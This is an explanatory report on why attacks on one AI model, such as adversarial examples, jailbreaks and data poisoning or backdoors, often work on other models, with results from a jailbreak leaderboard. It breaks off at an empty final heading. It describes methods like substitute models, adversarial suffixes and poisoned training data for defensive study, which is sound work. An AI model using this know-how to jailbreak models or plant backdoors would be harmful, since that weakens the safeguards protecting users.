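# Defending AI systems against vulnerabilities that transfer between models, from data collection to monitoring

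## What is a transferred vulnerability, and where in a model's life can it enter?

A transferred vulnerability is a weakness that someone finds in one AI model and can then exploit in another. An attacker prepares an attack on one model, called the source, and the attack transfers if it works on a different model, called the target. Researchers know the effect best from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye. If a second network that played no part in making the copy also mislabels it, the attack has transferred.

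A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer built safeguards to prevent. A jailbreak developed on one chatbot sometimes works on another.

### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the development of a large model into six stages. In the first, data collection and curation, developers gather an immense number of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the second, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, whenever the model makes mistakes on this data. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

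Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, and reward it for outputs that people prefer. This stage includes safety training, in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests. In the fourth stage, system integration, developers combine the model with other software, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. Deployment and release come next, followed by monitoring, when developers study how people use the system and update it.

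In practice the stages overlap, and different organisations often carry out different ones. A firm that sells a tool for medical notes may have fine-tuned a model that another company pretrained, and may know little about the pretraining data. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) sorted 93 threats from incident databases and the research literature, and found that testing, everyday use, training and data collection drew the most attacks. A language model did much of the sorting, so the ranking is rough, but the attacks clearly span the whole life of a model.

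### What an attacker can see

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's scheme (NIST, 2025), a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the network architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the weights but not the training data.

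A company that keeps its weights private and sells access through a website gives outsiders only black-box access. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of these models usually keep the training data private, so this is gray-box access by NIST's definition, but it allows most of what a white-box attacker would want to do.

Transfer lets an attacker develop an attack on a model that is open to inspection and then try it on a closed one. Some methods require no contact with the target until that final attempt, so the target's operator may find no earlier sign of the attack in its logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones, and that these flaws are harder to find through the closed model alone because its provider controls and monitors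 use.

Suitable stand-ins are easy to find. The same assessment, from February 2026, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. Two models of similar ability need not share their weaknesses, and researchers have to measure how often they do. Defenders can use the same stand-ins. Open weights let many more people look for flaws, and a company can test its own model against attacks that worked on an open one before anyone else does.

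### The first reports

Attacks on machine-learning systems are older than modern neural networks. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to demonstrations in 2004 against the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* their discovery that one attack could fool several neural networks. The result somewhat surprised them because they had expected the smallest change to an input that fools a network to be an accident of that network's training.

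Their clearest test used 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They split the images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second, and then altered a separate set of digits until the first network got every one wrong. The other network trained on the same half got 26.2% of these altered digits wrong. The network trained on the other half got 5.9% wrong, a small increase from about 2% on ordinary digits. When the researchers made the same alterations stronger, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of equal strength left the error rates below 3%, so the errors did not come from poor image quality. The effect of these particular alterations carried over even to a network that had never seen the first one's training data.

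In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also found that different models often make the same mistake. When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both got an altered digit wrong, the simple one gave the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Models with unrelated errors would not agree so often, and they took the agreement as a sign that models trained for the same task learn similar functions.

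In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) showed that an outsider could use transfer to attack a private system, which neither of the papers above had shown. They first found that examples made to fool one kind of model can also fool another kind. A decision tree, which works through a chain of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the altered digits made to fool logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the pixels. Deep networks were much more resistant to examples made with other kinds of model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. The researchers then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They trained a stand-in model, called a substitute, on the answers to 800 queries. Attacks prepared on the substitute made the Amazon classifier wrong on 96.19% of inputs and the Google one wrong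 on 88.94%.

Those classifiers were simple by present standards, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for a modern chatbot. The threat model has lasted: a private target, an outsider with customer access to it, and a substitute model on the outsider's own computer.

Research on transfer moved from images to language a few years later. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) studied triggers, short pieces of text that mislead a language system whatever other text they accompany. It reported that triggers for one question-answering system also worked, to some degree, on others with different architectures and different ways of splitting text into units. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported jailbreaks that carried over from open models to leading closed chatbots, although *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found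 such transfer inconsistent from one model to the next.

### Universal attacks and transferable attacks

A universal attack works across many inputs or requests, while a transferable attack works across many models. Much of this literature uses the two terms side by side, so they are easy to confuse.

The definitions make the difference plain. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern *v* that changes a network's answer on most images. If *k*(*x*) is the label that the network gives to image *x*, their condition is

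P( *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over natural images, δ is the share of failures that they tolerate, and a separate limit keeps *v* faint. There is one network here and one pattern, and only the image varies. Papernot and colleagues instead let every input *x* have its own alteration *r*ₓ, which they chose to fool a model *f*, and counted the inputs for which a different model *f*′ also changes its answer:

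*f*′(*x* + *r*ₓ) ≠ *f*′(*x*).

An attack can have either property without the other, and harmless cases of all four combinations exist.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) describe an attack with both properties in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They used a cheap model to find irrelevant sentences that lead stronger models to wrong answers when added after a mathematics problem. The sentences do not depend on the problem. One of them, a remark about how much cats sleep, doubled the chance of a wrong answer, according to heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models*.

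An attack can be universal but transfer poorly. One pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the image network GoogLeNet fooled it on 78.9% of images, but fooled another network, VGG-16, on only 39.2%. A pattern they made for VGG-19 transferred better, fooling every other network in the test on more than 53% of images. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found even less transfer between models that take both pictures and text, where universal image attacks on one model seldom worked on another.

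The altered digits from 2013 are examples of the remaining two cases. Szegedy and colleagues computed each alteration for a single image, without trying to make it work on others. The alterations that also fooled a second network were therefore transferable but not universal. Those that didn't fool it were neither, and they made up about 94% of the total when the second network was the one trained on the other half of the data.

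The distinction matters to defenders because an attack that transfers affects several owners at once, and a fix by one does not protect the others. A universal attack that works on only one closed model is also serious, but that model's owner can fix it in one place.

Some authors use "transferable" more broadly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Boundaries*, a survey of the field, count an attack as transferable if it works beyond its first target in any of six ways:

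- cross-instance: on other inputs from the same dataset
- cross-domain: on a model for the same task that learned from a different dataset
- cross-modality: on a different type of data, for instance from images to video
- cross-model: on a model with a different architecture or different weights
- cross-task: on a related task, such as locating objects instead of naming them
- cross-hardware: on a different physical device

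Under this scheme, a universal attack is a case of cross-instance transfer, while transfer in the ordinary sense is cross-model transfer. Anyone comparing success rates from different papers needs to check which kind each rate measures.

### Three routes from model to model

So far the attack has been an input, and the only connection between the two models has been a similar task. This is one way a weakness can transfer. The same input works on both models because training left them with the same weakness, and nobody had to tamper with either.

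Vulnerabilities can also enter through training data. Data poisoning means planting material in that data so that the trained model misbehaves. The result is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Developers draw on the same public internet, so one planted document can end up in several training sets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as the dataset grows, so very large datasets offer less protection than one might hope. The defender has two chances to stop a backdoor attack because, as NIST points out, the attacker has to influence both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger.

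A model can also inherit a weakness when a developer builds it from another model. The developer may fine-tune an existing model's weights or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used the outputs of its large model R1 to fine-tune smaller ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on open-weight models inherit those models' flaws along with their abilities.

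| Route | Where the weakness gets in | Where a defender can act |
|---|---|---|
| The same input works on both models | Pretraining and post-training | Post-training, by training on known attacks; system integration, by filtering inputs and outputs; monitoring, by spotting new attacks |
| The same poisoned data enters both training sets | Data collection, including the collection of fine-tuning data | Data collection, by checking sources and filtering; testing before release; system integration, by blocking inputs that carry a trigger |
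| One model comes from another's weights or outputs | The point at which a developer adopts the weights or outputs | The choice of the original model; post-training and testing of the new one; the original developer's decision to release |

The routes can combine in a single attack. Papernot and colleagues copied the target by training their substitute on its answers, then used the copy to find inputs that would fool both models. A company that fine-tunes a public model faces a related risk even if it never publishes its own version, because anyone can download the parent and study it closely.

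Vulnerabilities that spread by descent are also harder to repair. A provider that hosts a closed model can correct it for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. It cannot recall existing copies or make anyone install the new one. It also cannot rely on its filters, because anyone who runs a copy can switch them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that reliable techniques for defending open-weight models are less well studied than those for closed models.

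## Why does an attack built on one model work on another?

Researchers have offered several explanations for why separately trained models share weaknesses. The older ones come from studies of image classifiers, which are small enough to measure exactly. The newer ones concern language models and must account for a case in which attacks were expected to transfer but almost never did.

### Aligned gradients

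A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Together, the entries give the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. An attacker with full access to a model can compute this direction and change the image accordingly. An attacker who has only a stand-in model uses its gradient instead, hoping that the target's gradient points in roughly the same direction.

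Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this picture into a formula. Suppose that someone makes a change of size ε along the source model's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos θ,

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε × ‖*g*‖, so cos θ is the share of the damage that survives the transfer.

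An example with two pixels shows how much the angle matters. Let the target's gradient be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let ε be 0.1. A direct attack raises the target's loss by 0.5. If the source's gradient is (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and the transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.48. If the source's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is zero, so the attack has no effect on the target's loss, although it still raises the source's loss by 0.5.

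Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, with classifiers that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. For the digits, they trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned. The target's sensitivity also mattered. Among classifiers of the same type, the simpler ones had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Both factors also helped explain how much poisoned training data designed for one model damaged another.

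They also found that transfer depends on how much the loss changes when a developer trains the same kind of model on a fresh sample of data. If it changes a lot, an attack may exploit a quirk of one training run that other models will not share.

The formula treats the loss as linear, which is reasonable for small changes but less so for large ones. It also doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have aligned gradients.

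### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible inputs where its answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. They started from a test digit and moved in a fixed direction until one model's answer changed, then compared that distance with the distance needed to change another model's answer.

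For two ordinary neural networks, the average distance in the direction of an attack to the decision boundary of the model it was built on was 1.64, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. An attack that has crossed the first boundary therefore has to go only about a fifth further to cross the second. The attacks in this experiment moved the image by 5, far enough to cross both. For most pairs of models, including models of different types, the gap was smaller than the distance to the boundary. This was true even in random directions, so the boundaries are also similar in directions that attackers don't use.

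The team also counted the independent directions in which changing an image leads to a wrong answer. One simple network had about 44 per image on average, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design that suits images better, the first network had about 15, and about 2 of them fooled the second. The size of the region where two models share a weakness therefore varies with the models.

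Two models can both be accurate and fragile without sharing their weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a counterexample. They trained two classifiers to tell 3s from 7s: a linear model, which adds up weighted pixel values, and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pixels together. Both were more than 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model could compute it.

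After training on the new images, both models were still easy to fool, but the alterations that fooled one did not fool the other. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. Still, the result shows that for an attack to transfer, the models must depend on the same patterns as well as be easy to fool.

### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a reason why separately trained models so often do depend on the same patterns. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree in sign with the correct label:

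E[ *y* × *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

where E is the average over images. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[ min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

The shape of an animal's ears is a robust feature for recognising cats, because changing it visibly changes the picture. A faint texture might predict "cat" just as reliably, but a change too small to see could make it count against "cat". Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use both features.

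To show that such invisible features exist and carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an existing classifier labelled it a cat, then filed it under "cat". They did this for every image, using a fixed rule to choose each class's replacement. Then they trained a new classifier on the altered images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

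A person who learned from this set would fail the test, because every visible feature points to the wrong class. The new classifier got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. It can only have learned this from the imperceptible alterations. When the labels were chosen at random, the classifier got 63.3%, although some of that may come from visible features that happen to correlate with the labels. A classifier trained on the original data got 95.3%.

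To test the link to transfer, the researchers trained five network designs on the mislabelled set and compared how much each learned from it. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most. Five designs are a small sample, but a result from Preetum Nakkiran also supports the link. He built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and found that a classifier could not learn anything general from them. His examples also show that some adversarial examples have other causes, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

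If this account is right, the fragile patterns are in the data, and any accurate model trained on similar data will probably learn them. That would explain why the models' gradients align and their decision boundaries lie close together. It also fits the case of the 3s and 7s, where the planted signal created a pattern that only one of the two models could use.

### Similar representations in language models

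A language model's input is text, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts the way they can change a pixel. Jailbreaks also take many forms, from role-play to strings of nonsense, so one explanation may not fit them all. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a common factor in the models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for a text at each of its layers.

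One study compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, which gives 380 ordered pairs of source and target. It applied 33 known types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, more than two million in all. Another language model scored each response from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one.

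Repeated sampling matters because a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. Angell and colleagues call the average of the ten scores a jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that scores 0 nine times and 0.9 once has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9.

Measuring similarity between models is harder, because the numbers inside one model have no agreed meaning inside another and may not even be equally many. The researchers got around this by comparing neighbourhoods. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation of each. For each prompt they then listed the 100 others whose representations lay closest. If *G* is the full set of such links in one model and *G*′ the set in another, the similarity of the two models is

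*m* = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has.

A small example uses four prompts and one nearest neighbour for each. The prompts are requests for a soup recipe, a bread recipe, a poem about rain and a poem about soup. In one model, the two recipes are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two poems. The other model has the same links, except that the soup poem is closest to the soup recipe. The models share three links and each has one that the other lacks, so there are five different links in total and *m* = 3/5 = 0.6. With the real settings, two unrelated models would score about 0.005 by chance, and scores above 0.5 were rare.

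Angell and colleagues measured transfer between each pair of models by how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The score is not the share of jailbreaks that transfer. They also averaged the two directions of each pair, which hides any case where attacks transfer from one model to the other but not back.

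No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. High similarity therefore seems to be a reliable sign that attacks will transfer, but low similarity doesn't guarantee that they won't. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The correlation between similarity and transfer may not be causal, because models from one family often share training data and methods, which could produce both. The researchers also chose which layer to compare partly because it predicted transfer best, which may make the correlation look stronger than it is. When they trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests, both similarity and transfer rose. This is stronger evidence of a causal link, and it gives developers a reason to protect outputs from being copied.

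### The image jailbreaks that would not transfer

Images altered to fool one classifier can also fool another, and text jailbreaks can transfer between language models. But *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a study led by Rylan Schaeffer, reported that jailbreak images seldom transfer between models that take both pictures and text, even after the researchers tried many ways to make them transfer.

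The team attacked 30 models one at a time with images. Every image worked on the model it was made for and on no other, even when two models shared the same language model or the same image-processing part. An image prepared against eight models together jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

Some attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. Among models that started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data, an image that scored about 87.5% for harmful and helpful answers on the attacked model scored between 40% and 60% on the others, up from about 15% without the attack. Further training weakened the effect, and an image made for a model after one pass through its training data had lost most of its effect by the third. The researchers got strong transfer by attacking a group of near-copies of the target, so this limit on transfer doesn't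 protect a model if enough near-copies are available.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) independently reported that image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models of a different design.

Many of the models in Schaeffer's study had much in common, including entire components, but did not share the weakness. A theory based only on shared training data does not easily explain this.

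### Two networks with the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. An attack can change the input or the representation that a model computes from it. They argue that changes to the input can transfer because models trained for the same task respond to inputs in similar ways. Changes to a representation usually do not transfer, because each model arranges its internal numbers differently.

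They proved the point for a simple case. Network A turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

Network B has the same representation after a rotation, and weights that compensate for it. If the matrix *Q* describes the rotation, B's representation is *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and its weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*. Its output is

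(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · (*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*).

The rotation cancels, so A and B give the same output for every input. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart.

If an attacker changes the input from *x* to *x* + δ, the networks still give the same output, because they agree on every input. The attack therefore transfers fully, doing exactly the same harm to both.

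If the attacker instead leaves the input alone and adds a list of numbers *d* to the representation, A's output changes by *w* · *d*, while B's changes by (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · *d*, which equals *w* · (*Qd*). The rotation no longer cancels in B, so the two changes are the same for every *d* only if the rotation leaves the weights unchanged.

The smallest interesting case has *H* = 2. Let A's weights be (1, 0) and its representation of some input be (2, 3), so its output is 2. Let *Q* be a quarter turn. B's weights are then (0, −1) and its representation is (3, −2), which also gives 2. Adding (1, 0) to A's representation raises its output to 3. Adding the same (1, 0) to B's representation changes it to (4, −2), but B's output stays at 2. If a change to the input instead moves A's representation to (3, 3), it moves B's to (3, −3), and both outputs rise to 3.

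A quarter turn is a special case, so Gupta and colleagues worked out what happens with a rotation chosen at random. For an attacker who can add a fixed amount to A's representation, the most harmful choice points along *w*. The transfer ratio *R* is the effect of this attack on B divided by its effect on A:

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. The average of *R* is zero, because the attack is as likely to push B's output the wrong way as the right way.

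More informative is its average size without regard to sign. A random rotation sends *w* in a random direction, so *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in *H* dimensions. The squares of the *H* coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/*H* on average and a typical coordinate is about 1/√*H*. The exact average, for large *H*, is slightly smaller:

average of |*R*| ≈ √(2/(π*H*)).

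Several of the language models in the later tests have *H* = 4,096, for which the formula gives √(2/12,868), or about 0.012. This means that roughly 1.2% of the effect transfers, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

This average shrinks slowly as networks grow, halving when the representation becomes four times as long, but strong transfer becomes rare much faster. With *H* = 4,096, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect transfers in either direction is less than three in a billion.

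Real networks differ by much more than a rotation, as the researchers point out, and no two compute exactly the same function. The proof therefore gives no transfer rate for real models, but it shows that two models can share every weakness to altered inputs and almost none to altered representations.

### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Photographs altered to fool one network fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes made inside a network worked on that network but seldom on the others. However, changes at the earliest layer they tried sometimes transferred, perhaps because the representations have had little chance to diverge so soon after the input.

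The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers inserted where the representations of words would normally go. They don't correspond to any ordinary typed text. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on independently developed models of matching size. The results varied widely between repeated runs, which weakens the conclusion.

A second experiment with soft prompts supports this explanation by testing closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 versions. Soft prompts now transferred consistently between models. The versions' representations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models. A fine-tuned version of a public model apparently keeps much of the original's internal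 arrangement, and with it a weakness that unrelated models do not share.

The explanation for the failed image jailbreaks depends on how developers build many vision-language models. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers, and a small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and text together. On this view, text is the true input, while a picture works more like a soft prompt because it adds numbers directly to the language model's internal activity.

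If so, text jailbreaks should transfer between the same models where image jailbreaks had failed to, and they did. The researchers built each text attack using two vision-language models and tested it on 14 others. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across those models, and it tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

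The researchers then looked for where the representations diverge. Immediately after the projector, no two models represented the same photographs similarly. By the final layer, models that shared a language model represented them similarly again. When the researchers made their changes just after the projector, bypassing it, the attacks transferred. This is fairly direct evidence that the projector stops image attacks from transferring. It also fits an odd result from Schaeffer's earlier experiments, where training the projector in a separate stage was enough to stop transfer between models that had started out identical.

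The distinction between inputs and representations is the weakest part of the argument. A picture is plainly an input from the user's point of view, and altered pictures do transfer between image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues need the projector to explain why pictures should count as representations in one kind of system and as inputs in another, but they did not test models that process pictures and words in a common form from the start. They also cite other studies in which attack images did transfer between vision-language models, though those images were made for a narrower purpose, such as producing one particular answer, or relied on their visible content. The failed attempt was to find a single altered image that overrides the safeguards for any request, so it does not show that every image is harmless.

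### What predicts the transfer of suffixes

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside language models while an attack takes effect. The attacks are suffixes, nonsense strings that can make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The researchers collected 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models and tested them on 100 requests. They left out each suffix's original request, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

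Their analysis uses a 2024 discovery by Arditi and colleagues. Subtracting a model's average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of harmful ones gives a direction closely tied to refusal. Weakening a representation along this direction makes the model less likely to refuse, and strengthening it can make the model refuse even harmless requests.

The best general predictor of a suffix's success was how far it moved the representation away from refusal. Suffixes that moved it further worked on more requests in all four models. In three of the models, requests with a weaker initial refusal signal were also easier targets, after controlling for the other factors. Changes unrelated to the refusal direction had smaller effects, which helped in two models and hindered in the other two. Similarity of meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation,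 so a suffix found for one topic may well work on a different one.

Most of this concerns transfer between requests within one model, which is closer to universality than to the usual meaning of transfer. The team tested only one pair of models against each other. Suffixes from a Llama model worked on a Qwen model, and the same factors helped predict which ones. Almost nothing transferred from Qwen to Llama, and no factor had a statistically significant effect in that direction. Averaging the two directions could hide this imbalance. The Llama model was harder to jailbreak, so the imbalance is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' finding that the target's own resistance matters as well as its similarity to the source.

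### Where the explanations meet, and what defenders can do with them

These accounts agree that an attack transfers to the extent that the target model shares whatever the attack exploits in the source model. They differ over what the models must share. Demontis and colleagues point to the gradient around a particular input, and Ilyas and colleagues point to a set of fragile patterns in the data. Angell and colleagues compare which prompts a model places near one another, whereas the result of Gupta and colleagues depends on the exact coordinates.

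The last two papers are mostly compatible, even though one makes similar representations the cause of transfer and the other finds that models with the same behaviour may have representations that do not match. In the proof, the representations of networks A and B differ by a rotation, which does not change which points are neighbours, so the two networks would get a perfect similarity score from Angell and colleagues. That score would correctly predict that they share every attack on the input, including jailbreaks written in words. It would wrongly predict transfer only for attacks that act on the representation directly. The measurements in the later paper fit this reading. Some pairs of unrelated language models scored as high as 0.99 on a second similarity measure that also ignores rotation, although soft prompts did not transfer between them.

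A company can check how easily attacks might transfer from public classifiers to its own by measuring how closely their gradients align, without carrying out any attack. Simplifying its classifier to make the gradients smaller should help against attacks from every source, but may reduce accuracy on the original task.

The shared-features explanation implies that keeping a model's design secret gives limited protection if competitors train on similar data. It also suggests that developers could reduce the problem before training by changing the data. Ilyas and colleagues removed most of the fragile features from their dataset, and a classifier trained on the result in the ordinary way was much harder to fool. Nobody has shown that this would work for the enormous text collections used to train language models. The counterexample from Tramèr and colleagues supports making models differ on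 purpose, though it also implies that each model would still need protection from attacks made specifically for it.

The owner of a closed language model can use the neighbourhood measure with only harmless prompts. If the model is very similar to a public one, the owner should assume that strong jailbreaks of the public model will work on theirs and test those first. The owner should still run those tests if the similarity score is low. Angell and colleagues also recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers, because a developer can inspect and update these without retraining the model.

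Firms that build on public models have particular reason to be careful, because Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on a model's internal representations transferred between models in the same family. An outsider normally cannot alter those representations directly in a hosted model, but an image may have a similar effect. Schaeffer's team reported that attacks failed to transfer between more distant models, but firms that use a public vision-language model with little further training should not count on the same protection.

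The suffix study suggests a way to monitor for these attacks. If successful suffixes push a model's internal activity away from refusal, a developer with access to that activity could check for that shift, even when the text is unfamiliar. Ball and colleagues did not build such a detector, and an attacker who knew about one could try to avoid it.

Some of this advice may soon be outdated. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the representations of large models are converging as the models improve, whatever their design or training data. Gupta and colleagues note that, if this is true, attacks on representations could begin to transfer between unrelated models too. Angell and colleagues found a tighter relationship among their larger models, which is compatible with that prediction, but their models all date from 2024 and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

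## How often do attacks carry over between current models?

Current models differ widely in how easily they break. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs contests in which outsiders try to get past AI models' safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts in the November 2026 contest succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break of the 24 models, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

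Such rates don't show whether the attacks that broke one model would also break another. To find out, researchers either run the same set of attacks on several models or take attacks that worked on one model and try them on others.

### One set of attacks on four flagship models

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran one set of attacks on the flagship models of four companies in the summer of 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

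The team started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so they drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on all four models.

The harmful requests covered five fields, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got a model to give real help with at least three quarters (54) of the requests in a field. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 new requests and ran only the attacks that passed both rounds on the full set.

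| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one field, but none was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks may still have worked on some individual requests to those two models. The result suggests that an attack's success on one flagship model may be a poor predictor of its success on another. It is not quite a test of transfer, because nobody built the attacks against one particular source model.

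The results for biology suggest that whether an attack carries over depends largely on the target's safeguards. Random search found universal jailbreaks of both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every field except biology. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of those about biology before the model began to answer, but no more than 3% in any other field. The figures for Grok were at least 80% in biology and at most 39% in other fields.

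Scoring errors may also have contributed. In a hand-checked sample, FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the bar. Still, ten of the expert's attacks cleared the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

Newer models are not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 resisted those biology attacks, but random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall than for Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had already resisted every attack in the set.

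### What the dollar figures mean

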